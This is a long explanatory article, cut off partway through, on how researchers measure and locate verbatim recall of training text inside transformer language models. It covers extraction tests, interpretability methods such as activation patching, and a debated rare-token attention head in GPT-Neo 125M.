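# How transformer language models recall training passages word for word

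## What counts as word-for-word recall, and how can it be watched inside a model?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training on a very large collection of documents gives it general abilities (grammar, facts, the usual shape of a news story). Most of those documents can't be recovered word for word from the trained model, but some passages can. Given the opening of such a passage, the model continues with the exact words that followed it in the training data, occasionally for pages. This behaviour is called verbatim recall. It matters to courts and privacy regulators, and it is also useful to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Because these researchers know the exact output in advance, they can investigate which words of the prompt trigger the passage, which parts of the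 network produce it, and how far into the computation the next word becomes fixed.

Most of the evidence about what happens inside a model during recall comes from models with 125 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). Researchers study models this small by current standards for practical reasons.

### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a longer text, a program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, which is why most experiments on verbatim recall use it. Chatbots more often use sampling, which draws the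 next token at random according to the probabilities.

The choice between sampling and greedy decoding makes a large difference over a long passage, because the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, sampling produces the full run only about once in 200 attempts ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$). Greedy decoding produces it every time, because it always picks the top-ranked token, however narrow the lead.

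Inside the model, each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ the output of its feed-forward layer (MLP). Nothing overwrites the old vector outright; each component adds to it. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

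An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the residual stream. The query and key parameters therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and the value parameters determine what information it takes from them. GPT-Neo 125M, which comes up often below, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

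The feed-forward layer transforms the vector at one position without access to any other. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that components can pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream, and that only attention heads read from earlier positions. So if a word 30 tokens back affects the next word during verbatim recall, at least one attention head must have carried information about that word forward. Even if feed-forward weights hold the text of a passage, they can respond only to what is already in the vector at a single position.

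### Testing for verbatim recall

The usual test splits a piece of training text into a prefix and a continuation. The model receives the prefix as its prompt and must reproduce the continuation under greedy decoding. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 tokens as the usual length for each part, and as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as valid evidence.

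Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used this version on GPT-Neo 125M in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. Their score, exact match (EM), is the number of generated tokens that agree with the training text before the first mismatch. They counted a paragraph as memorized if its EM was 50, and 442 of 13,450 paragraphs met this threshold. The comparison group was the 12,422 paragraphs with an EM of 10 or less, and the few hundred in between were left out of both groups. They had first filtered the pool to make it more varied, dropping paragraphs with words such as "license" and "copyright" and those in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct. Because of this filtering, the memorized paragraphs' share of the pool is a poor measure of how much of its training data the model can reproduce.

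Studies of Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly use a shorter test. A sequence is 32-extractable if the model, given 32 tokens of it, generates the next 32 exactly.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) measure how many tokens a model recalls, rather than only whether it recalls a passage. They prompt the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the passage, let it generate 64 tokens each time, and record the longest run that matches the passage from the first generated token on. They leave out prompts that already contain the first eight tokens of the continuation, since the model could copy those. Trying many starting points can reveal recall that a single fixed prefix would miss.

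Small numerical differences can change the result of an all-or-nothing test. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, drew sequences from a published list of 32-extractable ones and re-ran the test on Pythia models. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences failed, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed. The failures were probably caused by tiny numerical differences between hardware and software set-ups. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one greedy decoding picks, and a single wrong token makes the whole sequence fail.

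A short match is also weak evidence of recall, since a good model will sometimes guess ten ordinary words correctly. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study prompted OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, with 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in that corpus and from 5,000 comparable passages written after its cutoff date. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so prediction alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. The 32-token standard of the Pythia studies lies between these two lengths. Some of the sequences that pass it are probably good guesses, particularly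 where the text follows a pattern.

A model's failure to reproduce a passage proves even less, because the model can store the passage in its weights and still not produce it from the prefix a researcher tried.

One of Stoehr and colleagues' 442 paragraphs, a sign-up box from a news site, is an example of a pass. The prefix contains a remark about headlines out of Washington, an invitation to subscribe to a newsletter named "The D.C. Brief", and a request for a valid email address. It ends partway through a sentence about promotional offers, at "via email from". GPT-Neo 125M continues with "TIME. You can unsubscribe at any time.", followed by references to the terms of use and privacy policy and a notice about reCAPTCHA. All 50 generated tokens match the original, including a stray space before one full stop. The 50 tokens end at "Thank you! For your".

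Much of this is standard sign-up text, so a model that had never seen this particular box might still get a good part of it right. The magazine's name is harder to guess because it doesn't appear in the prefix. Stoehr and colleagues then replaced one token of the prefix with a random one. The model now produced a web address, followed by a description of The D.C. Brief as a weekly newsletter with news from the Washington area. This text was fluent and on topic but didn't match the training text, so something in the original prefix had been triggering the recall.

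### Models whose training text can be searched

A researcher can call an output recall only if they know the model saw the text in training. Most companies do not publish their training data, which rules out most models, including most of those with downloadable weights. GPT-Neo and Pythia are exceptions. Both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text and code from 22 sources that anyone can search. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) chose Pythia for this reason in *Guess or Recall?*. Pythia also comes with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training, and Pythia models of every size saw the data in the same order. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training corpus, so researchers search OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of it.

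Stoehr and colleagues chose the smallest GPT-Neo partly because it is small enough for a person to plot and inspect its components one by one. Larger open models now exist, but searching their training data takes a lot of computing time. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) indexed the training corpus of OLMo 3 32B, which has about 6 trillion tokens. The indexing took between 60,000 and 70,000 hours of processor time.

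Large models recall training text verbatim, but very unevenly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The model had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book, but for most of the 200 books they tested, less than 2% of the text was recoverable. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the same *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word on a plain request,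 though most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. Recall also depends heavily on the prompt. When Barmina and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B and two 7B models the first 50 tokens of training documents, between 0.14% and 0.52% of the outputs were entirely training text for 50 tokens or more. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the share was at most 0.03%.

### Tools for looking inside

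The quickest way to look inside is the layer-by-layer readout, which most papers call the logit lens. It takes the vector $h_\ell$ after a middle layer and applies the output matrix $W_U$ to it, as if the model stopped there:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. For the D.C. Brief paragraph, one would read the last position of the prefix after each of the 12 layers and note where "TIME" first ranks highest and where its probability starts to rise.

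The readout assumes that a middle layer already stores information in the format that the output matrix uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the method's critical limitation, and adds that the method is correlational because it decodes tokens without testing whether they affect the computation. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop in rank later, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token. The readout is least reliable in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that very frequent tokens dominate. That paper uses a correction called the tuned lens, which trains a small translation for each layer so that its vectors fit the output matrix better. A memorized word that first appears at layer 9 may therefore have been determined earlier, in a form that the plain readout cannot decode.

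Gradient attribution borrows a calculation from training. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens, and its gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Stoehr and colleagues compute the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the continuation alone, and score component $c$ of layer $l$ by the largest absolute gradient among its weights:

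$$\Delta\theta_{l,c} = \max_d \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}} \right|$$

The same calculation also works on the vectors passing through the model, where it gives a separate score for each token position. One backward pass scores every component, which makes the method good for narrowing a search. However, it measures the response to a very small change. The loss may be sensitive to a weight that doesn't store the passage, and switching a component off entirely may have quite a different effect. Memorized text also has smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicts it well, so the distribution of scores across layers is more informative than their size. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how much gradients explain, and they checked their gradient results against other methods.

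Ablation removes a component and measures what changes. Eichin and colleagues set small groups of Pythia's weights to zero and counted how many sequences remained 32-extractable. They also tracked the loss on a control sample of other text. Ablation results mean little without some such check, because a model with enough damage reproduces nothing. Two problems remain even with the check. First, zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal operation, so the rest of the network receives input unlike anything it met in training. *reward-lens* (2026) singles out zero ablation as especially prone to this. Eichin and colleagues partly addressed this problem by replacing weights with the average of their group, which worked about as well as zeroing them. Second, later components can make up for a missing one, as *Information Flow Routes* (2024) notes, and this self-repair can make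 an important component look unimportant.

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, leaves a model's weights unchanged and overwrites some activations (internal values) during a run with ones saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the D.C. Brief case, a researcher could save the vectors from the intact prefix, run the model on the prefix with the changed token, and insert one saved vector at one layer and position. If the model outputs "TIME" again, that vector carried enough of the missing information to restore it. Inserting a vector from the changed-prefix run into the intact run tests whether recall depended on that location. Stoehr and colleagues patched in both directions at the position of the changed token. Huang and colleagues instead use replacement vectors from random Pile text, which removes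 any information about the prefix at that location. A changed output then shows that the location mattered, but not what information it held.

Patching provides causal evidence, which the readout cannot, so later arguments about triggers rely heavily on it. But its results depend on the set-up, including the contrasting input the researcher picks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that changing how the effect is measured or how the input is corrupted could change the interpretation. Some corruptions also seemed to push the model into abnormal states. When two patching studies disagree, they may have been testing different things.

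### Planting passages on purpose

Every method so far examines a finished model and compares memorized text with other text that may also differ in topic, style or difficulty. The cleaner comparison is between that model and one trained identically but without the passage. Huang and colleagues approximated this comparison.

The researchers made two copies of a saved Pythia checkpoint. The control model continued training on the original data, and the treatment model continued on the same data in the same order, except that a planted passage replaced the next sequence at regular intervals. They used 100 passages of 256 tokens each, taken from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff date, and verified that each overlapped with the Pile by fewer than 50 characters. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage into random order to test recall of text with almost no predictable structure.

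The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients, which the Pythia release does not include. Starting these averages from scratch would give the first few batches too much influence. For the main experiments, the team therefore rebuilt the averages by training forward from an earlier checkpoint before planting any passages.

A researcher can use this pair to check each token of a recalled passage against the control model. If the control model also predicts the token, then predicting it did not require exposure to the passage. The two models are also similar enough that the researcher can copy internal vectors from one into the other.

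The planting experiments only simulate ordinary training, where copies of a passage are scattered over the whole run. In the experiments on recall length, the planted passages appeared once every 10,000 or 50,000 training examples during a short stretch of additional training. The team took that range from a trial in which the 160M model memorized some sequences but not others. Most of the planting experiments used Pythia 160M and 2.8B, with a few checks at 6.9B.

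### Recited, recollected and reconstructed sequences

Sequences that pass the same test may have little else in common. A software licence that occurs thousands of times in the corpus can pass it, and so can a list of consecutive numbers that any competent model would continue correctly. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 32-extractable sequences of the Pythia models into classes using only properties of the text and the corpus.

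A recited sequence is one with more than five copies in the training data. Typical examples are scripture, legal boilerplate and the standard opening lines of web pages. The D.C. Brief box presumably counts too, since a news site would print it under many articles. The cutoff is based on measurements of Pythia 12B, where the gap in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) between memorized and other sequences was widest at six copies and nearly vanished for heavily duplicated text.

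Reconstructed sequences follow a pattern that the prompt already reveals. The pattern must be either a repeated short phrase, as in "Go Go Go", or a series that counts upward, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model could produce either without having been trained on that exact sequence. Prashanth and colleagues deliberately kept the rule narrow, so text that is predictable in other ways, such as a form letter with a few blanks, does not count as reconstructed.

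Recollected sequences are the remaining ones, which have five or fewer copies and fit neither of the two patterns. They are puzzling because the model seems to have learned them from a handful of exposures. Many are legal or religious texts, which one would expect to be common. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has memorized small variations, such as a different translation of a verse or a different section number. Because the count includes only exact copies, a passage can be counted as rare and still have many near-copies in the corpus.

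Recited sequences are the majority at every model size. The recollected share grows fastest, from 4.49% of extractable sequences in the 70M model to 11.34% in the 12B model, while the reconstructed share barely rises. Eichin and colleagues kept the threshold of five and removed the reconstructed sequences before their analysis. Dentan and colleagues dispute that the three classes correspond to different mechanisms inside the model, but the labels are still useful for describing which texts an experiment used.

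## Which words in the prompt set off recall, and does one attention head pick them out?

Changing one token was enough to stop GPT-Neo 125M from reciting the D.C. Brief sign-up box. To find out which tokens recall depends on, Stoehr and colleagues changed each token of the prefix in turn, in many paragraphs. They also found an attention head that attends mainly to rare tokens, and suggested that the model might look up a memorized paragraph by its rare words. The replacement experiment gives direct evidence that single tokens can matter a great deal, at least in this small model. The evidence for lookup by rare words is weaker, because heads that attend mainly to rare tokens also occur in models that are not reciting anything.

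### Replacing one token at a time

The researchers take a 50-token prefix and replace its first token with one drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The model then generates 50 tokens greedily, and the researchers record how far EM falls. They restore the original token and repeat the test for each remaining token in the prefix. A large fall means that recall depended on the replaced token.

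In the sign-up box, replacing "email" in the phrase "valid email address" did the most damage. It cut EM by 45, so the model reproduced only the first five tokens of the continuation, even though this "email" comes about 20 tokens before the continuation. Other memorized paragraphs also had a few distinctive tokens, some of them early in the prefix, and replacing one of these could do as much damage.

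Stoehr and colleagues then averaged the falls at each position, using 50 memorized paragraphs and 50 from the comparison group. Later tokens mattered more on average, as one would expect of any language model, since the next word usually depends most on the last few.

The memorized paragraphs were harder to disturb than the comparison paragraphs. (The model doesn't reproduce the comparison paragraphs, so their outputs were compared with the model's own undisturbed output.) The researchers explain that memorized text is more firmly "baked" into the model, while other text has several about equally likely continuations, so a small change can switch the model from one to another. This fits greedy decoding, where the output changes only when another token becomes more probable than the top one, and memorized tokens tend to be far more probable than the alternatives. But the robustness may then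 come from confidence alone. Highly predictable text that the model had never seen might be just as hard to disturb, and the experiment didn't test any.

EM also exaggerates some of the damage, because it stops counting at the first wrong token. For example, the continuation of another memorized paragraph, a newsletter sign-up form from *The Nation*, opens with "three actions in your inbox every week". After a replacement in the prefix, GPT-Neo 125M wrote "03 in your inbox every week", then continued with the original thank-you message, subscription offer and appeal for support, word for word. EM scores this as a complete failure, the same as the D.C. Brief case, where the model did fail to reproduce the text. An average over many paragraphs mixes both kinds of result.

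Most of the disturbed continuations were still grammatical and on topic, and the researchers treat them as acceptable paraphrases of the originals. A few were not, such as a list of baseball trademarks that turned into a garbled sentence about "the Koehlers" and their logo.

Replacing a token also inserts a new one, which could itself disrupt recall. Only 34,562 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens occur in the study's corpus, so a random replacement is usually a rare token that doesn't fit its surroundings. When recall fails, the cause may be the loss of "email" or the odd token in its place. Deleting the token, or replacing it with an ordinary word, would help to separate these two effects.

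### Prefix sensitivity in larger models

Later work tried rougher changes on bigger models, and some of the results seem at first to contradict the finding that memorized text is harder to disturb. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced, deleted, inserted or swapped tokens in 32-token prefixes given to Pythia models from 70M to 12B. Replacing 30 of the 32 tokens lowered Pythia 12B's score by 0.6 on memorized sequences and by only 0.01 on the others.

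The conflict comes mostly from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of adjacent token pairs in the true continuation that also appeared in the output, and called a sequence memorized if this share was above 0.5. Sequences that weren't memorized therefore started with low scores that had little room to fall, whereas in the GPT-Neo experiment the outputs of both groups started from full agreement. Failed recall is also to be expected when only two tokens of the prefix are left.

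A second apparent conflict is harder to dismiss. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied six families of models with public training data, the largest of them 32B. They left the prompt unchanged and added random noise to the residual stream after the first layer, at 10% to 50% of the typical size of the values there. They then compared the attention heads with those in a run without noise. Similarity dropped in the early layers and recovered in later ones, so the models were removing part of the noise. The recovery was weaker for memorized sequences. Chen and colleagues conclude that recall uses more sensitive pathways, and take this as a sign that specific components support it.

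Both findings can be true. The noise experiment measures how far internal states move, while the replacement experiment measures whether the output changes. If a memorized token is much more probable than the alternatives, it can remain the top prediction even when the states behind it have shifted. Adding noise at every position also does a different kind of damage from changing one word. Whether memorized text is robust therefore depends on the type of disturbance and on whether one measures internal states or output.

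Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the prefix a model needs by finding the smallest number of context tokens that still produced the whole memorized continuation, then dividing it by the original 32. In Pythia and StarCoder (a family of models for code), 16 tokens or fewer were often enough, a ratio of 0.5 or less. The ratio generally fell with model size up to about 7B, often levelled off between 7B and 13B, and fell again at 32B. Recall in these models therefore does not usually require every distinctive word in a prefix.

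The opposite change is to keep the whole prefix and put other text in front of it. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* with three chat-tuned models, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They drew 50,000 random passages from the web pages in the Pile and measured the probability of the next 32 tokens after prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. They tested each passage with nothing before the prefix, with the most closely related document from a collection of 67,655 before it, and with the least related document before it.

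The standard for an extractable passage was looser than a greedy match. The log-probability of the 32 tokens had to be above −16, an average of about 61% per token. Adding a document almost never moved a passage across this threshold unless it was already close, and more passages dropped below it than rose above. With longer prefixes, the set of extractable passages became steadily more similar across the three conditions. So models of 7B to 8B can still recall firmly memorized text despite a page of unrelated words, provided that the prefix is intact. However, Meta has not released Llama 3's training data, so nobody outside the company can check that it included these passages.

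### The head that attends to rare tokens

In GPT-Neo 125M, Stoehr and colleagues traced the distinctive tokens to a single attention head, L1H2 (layer 1, head 2). Both numbers count from 0, so this is the third head of the second layer. They had already singled out the head's value weights using gradient attribution, and next examined which tokens it attends to.

For the D.C. Brief paragraph, the researchers measured the attention weights from the first generated token to each of the 50 prefix tokens. Head 2 gave high weight to "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 of the same layer gave more weight to punctuation and function words such as "of". They also measured how sensitive the loss was to the value vectors at each position. For head 2, sensitivity was high at similar tokens, including the "email" whose replacement had done the most damage.

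They then checked whether this pattern held across the corpus. They ranked the prefix tokens of every paragraph by how often each token occurs, from 0 for the rarest to 49 for the most frequent, with tied tokens sharing a rank. They ran each paragraph through the model and added up the attention that each head gave to each rank. For head 2, the total fell steadily as the tokens became more frequent, with a correlation of −0.97, the strongest of any head in the layer.

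That correlation is easy to overinterpret because each of the 50 or so data points is a sum over thousands of paragraphs, which cancels out most of the variation between them. A head that gave rarer tokens only slightly more weight each time could produce a correlation just as strong, so the figure does not show how often the head picks out the rarest word of a particular paragraph. Ties also leave many paragraphs with no token at the highest ranks, which lowers the totals at the frequent end for every head. The contrast between head 2 and its neighbours is therefore more informative than the correlation itself.

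"Rare" here also means rare relative to the rest of the prefix. "Email" is common on the web, and it ranks as rare in this prefix only because it appears among even more common words like "to", "the" and "a". A general preference for content words over function words would give much the same ranking.

The correlation's most important limit is that it was calculated over every paragraph in the corpus, and only about 3% of these were memorized. It therefore describes how head 2 behaves on text in general, including thousands of paragraphs that the model can't reproduce. Head 2 could still take part in recall, but the correlation is no evidence that it does.

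### A bag of rare words

Stoehr and colleagues suggest how the head might be connected to recall. The model might compute a signature for each paragraph, a "bag of its rare words" (the words without their order), and use it to look the paragraph up in a memory of paragraphs seen in training.

An attention head could build a signature of a passage from its rare tokens, because the head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If nearly all the weight falls on rare tokens, the sum mostly contains information about those tokens. Addition ignores order, so rearranging the tokens would leave the sum about the same, except for any positional information in the vectors. Later layers could respond to a particular sum by raising the probability of the words that followed those tokens in training. Few paragraphs in a corpus contain "Subscribe", "Washington" and "Brief" within 50 tokens of each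 other, so a signature built from those words would match few passages. This would also explain how changing one word 20 tokens back can stop the model from recalling a passage.

The researchers suggested this possibility but did not test it, and their own example counts somewhat against it. The D.C. Brief prefix contains "email" twice, once in "valid email address" and once in "via email from", two tokens before the end. The replacement that destroyed recall removed the first and left the second. A list of the rare words in the prefix would still have included "email", though it would also have gained a random word. The signature could fail here only if it depended on how often a word occurs, where it stands, or the absence of words foreign to the prefix, and each of these would make it less like a plain bag of words.

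A signature for a whole paragraph also can't determine which token comes next, because it stays nearly the same while the model writes 50 different tokens. The bag can therefore be at most part of the mechanism. Some other part of the computation has to track the position in the text, most obviously by using the last few tokens, which mattered most in the averages by position.

The hypothesis also assumes that the two experiments identified the same tokens. The replacement experiment found tokens that recall depends on, and the attention analysis found a head that attends to rare tokens. The evidence that these overlap is a handful of words in one sign-up box. A stronger test would check, across all the memorized paragraphs, whether replacing the rarer tokens in a prefix disrupts recall more, but the study published averages by position rather than by rarity.

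Activation patching could have supplied the missing evidence. Stoehr and colleagues tried it on 50 paragraphs, measuring the effect on the first output token that had changed. They report that it pointed to different components than the gradients had. Gradients of the activations at the replaced token were largest for keys and queries in layer 2, one layer above the proposed memorization head. Elsewhere they write that their methods point to similar components, which is hard to reconcile with the patching result. However, these tests covered only the point where the output first departs from the training text, so they could have missed a head that helped at every later step.

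### Rare-word heads in models that recite nothing

Attention heads that pick out rare words were known before anyone connected them with memorization. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined transformers trained to translate English into Russian, German or French. In these models, a separate encoder with 48 attention heads reads the source sentence. In every model, one head in the encoder's first layer contributed far more to the translation than the other heads in that layer, and it attended to the least frequent words in the sentence.

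The strongest figures come from an English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, in which the head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences where even the rarest token is among the 500 most frequent. In models trained on more formal text, the head pointed to one of the two rarest tokens in just over half of cases. Because these percentages are based on single sentences, they measure such a head's consistency better than a correlation over sums does. When Voita and colleagues pruned the subtitle model from 48 encoder heads to 17, a rare-word head remained.

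A head that attends to rare words is useful for translation because those words carry much of a sentence's meaning, so finding one in a translation encoder doesn't suggest that the encoder is recalling memorized text. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), the same group found a related effect in language models. They prevented all other positions from attending to a chosen token and measured how much the vectors at those positions changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. The effect was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the language model.

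The extreme influence of rare tokens did not appear in the lower layers of a model trained to fill in masked words. That training hides some input tokens and replaces others with random ones, which probably teaches the model not to rely too much on any single word. Applying the same sort of corruption elsewhere also removed the effect. The weight on rare tokens therefore seems to come from the training task, and explaining it doesn't require a store of memorized passages.

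Results from BERT, an older masked-word model, support the same conclusion. According to *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (2022), most heads in BERT's last layer gave more weight to frequent tokens after ordinary training. After further training for document search, where rare query words are the most useful, some of those heads favoured rare tokens instead.

In GPT-style models, a preference for rare tokens could also be a by-product of piecing words together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, took apart the first attention layer of GPT-2 small (124M), which has as many layers and heads as GPT-Neo 125M, using only its weights. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$ splits into two terms:

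$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top + b\, x_j^\top$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the input vectors at the two positions, and $W$ and $b$ combine the head's query and key parameters. The $W$ term compares the two tokens, while the $b$ term depends only on the earlier token, so it measures how strongly that token attracts attention regardless of context. A head could favour rare tokens through either term.

Judged by how it compares tokens, head 7 was the best in the layer at linking a piece of a word or name to the piece that belongs before it, such as "iens" to "al" in "aliens", or "Jackson" to "Peter". Fragments and names are mostly rarer than function words, so a head that does this would probably give rare tokens more weight in any text. Whether this also explains L1H2 is an open question, because the method of Kamoda and colleagues relies on the first layer receiving only token and position information.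 L1H2 is one layer up, where the vector at "email" already contains some information about the words before it.

GPT-2 small also builds something very much like a bag of words. In a 2025 post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2*, Alex Gibson shows that six of the twelve heads in its first layer attend to earlier tokens with a weight that fades over about 50 positions, and that their combined output is roughly

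$$\sum_i \mathrm{pos}_i \, e(x_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pos}_i$ depends only on how far back the token is and $e(x_i)$ only on which token it is. One of the six gives more weight to keywords than to function words, another does the reverse, and a third treats them about equally. Neurons in the feed-forward layer that follows use this summary to recognize what kind of text they are in. One responds to religious writing, for instance, and another distinguishes British from American contexts. The formula is approximate. It predicts fairly well whether a neuron will be active, but is noisy about how strongly.

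The signature that the hypothesis requires exists in a close relative of GPT-Neo 125M, where it helps predict ordinary text. The model could still use it to recall memorized passages. A summary such as "newsletter sign-up, American politics" would help the model recall the D.C. Brief box, just as it would help with any new text of that kind. If summaries in larger models fade over a similar distance, this could be one reason why a document placed before a 128-token prefix affects those models so little.

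Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether recall needs a special head. They froze all the attention weights of a Pythia 160M checkpoint, then trained it on passages it had never seen. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still learned to recite 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what it recited when all its weights could change. Heads that had formed before the model saw the passages were good enough to retrieve them. When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model with frozen attention could not learn to recite it, so the result holds for text that appears fairly often.

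Searches in other models have not found the same head as L1H2. In the smaller Pythia models, Eichin and colleagues found a head in layer 0 whose removal nearly ends recall, but they found no such head in Pythia models with 1.4B or more parameters. Chen and colleagues report that the layers containing the important heads differ between model families.

### Shuffled passages

Huang and colleagues compared how easily a model memorizes passages in their original order and with their tokens shuffled. If rare words set off recall, word order should matter little, and the shuffled passages should be about as easy to memorize as the originals. Earlier research had suggested that odd text might even be easier to memorize, because its unusual sequences of tokens could act as identifiers. Alternatively, normal text might be easier, because the model can already predict much of it.

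They planted each passage and its shuffled version in the training data of Pythia 160M and 2.8B, starting from checkpoints saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. The 160M model was trained on each passage 40 times and the 2.8B model 20 times, once every 50,000 examples. On average, both models reproduced longer stretches of the originals than of the shuffled versions, except for the 2.8B model at 10,000 steps. When passages appeared five times as often, the gap narrowed, especially for the 160M model, but the 2.8B model still did worse on shuffled text at 1,000 and 80,000 steps.

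Models also recall original passages better than shuffled ones after a single exposure. After training on an original passage once in a batch of 128 examples, Pythia 6.9B could recite about 12 tokens of it at best. For shuffled passages, the most was about 5 tokens, regardless of model or batch size. Huang and colleagues conclude that recall is "more complex than recalling a sequence based on some unique identifiers".

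This is good evidence that rare words alone are not enough to trigger recall. It is weaker evidence about the lookup itself, because shuffling breaks up the word order in the prefix, which might spoil the key, and also makes the continuation far harder to store. Grammar and topic help the model predict many of the tokens in normal text, but it has to learn each token of shuffled text separately. A model with a perfect rare-word key could therefore find the right passage and still recite less of it. The training curves are consistent with this reading. The perplexity of the shuffled passages that the models did memorize fell faster than that of the originals, so the models were learning them quickly from a much worse start.

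A cleaner test would train on normal text and scramble only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with swapped prefixes come close to this. Swapping keeps every token in the prefix, so recall should still work if it depends only on which tokens are present. In Pythia 12B, going from 2 swaps to 16 raised the entropy of the next-token probabilities (a measure of the model's uncertainty) from 2.3 to 3.8. Deleting the same numbers of tokens raised it about as much, from 2.4 to 3.7. This is evidence against recall that ignores word order, but it isn't conclusive, because the averages include sequences the model had not memorized and scrambling makes any text harder to continue.

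Token counts in memorized text don't support the hypothesis either. If rare words made good keys, we might expect memorized passages to contain many of them. Chen and colleagues found that token frequencies in memorized and unmemorized sequences overlap heavily, and that very low frequencies are more typical of unmemorized text. Part of the reason is probably that about three quarters of what the Pythia models memorize is code and similar material, which repeats the same few tokens.

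Rare tokens do seem to matter more in text without clear structure. Huang and colleagues replaced internal states at different positions of the prefix in Pythia 160M to see which ones each recited token depended on. In ordinary prose and code, the dependencies often followed the structure of the text, so that a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. In passages without clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the prefix, and in particular on its rarer tokens. This is reasonable, since a shuffled passage or a string of identifiers has no grammar to rely on, which leaves its unusual tokens as the best cues. Huang and colleagues add that transformers that never saw the passage also follow syntax and attend to rare tokens in these ways. In Pythia 6.9B, some prompts still produced the memorized text after their names or numbers were changed, so no particular token had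 to be in the prefix.

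## At what depth is the next word chosen, and where does the model become confident?

In GPT-Neo 125M, the words "via email from", which trigger recall, pass through 12 layers before the model outputs the recalled word, "TIME". In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied recall in GPT-2 and BERT models with 110 to 774 million parameters. The memorized word first rose to the top of the model's ranking and gained most of its probability only in later layers. They took this as a sign that models store and retrieve memorized information in their early layers. Later work found a similar order on ordinary text, and in GPT-2 the rise to the top takes up more than half of the layers.

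### Idioms with only one ending

Haviv and colleagues looked for prompts that a model could complete correctly only from memory. They identified these prompts by two conditions rather than by searching a training corpus. Each prompt must have a single correct next word, whatever text surrounds it, and removing or changing any part of the prompt must allow other endings.

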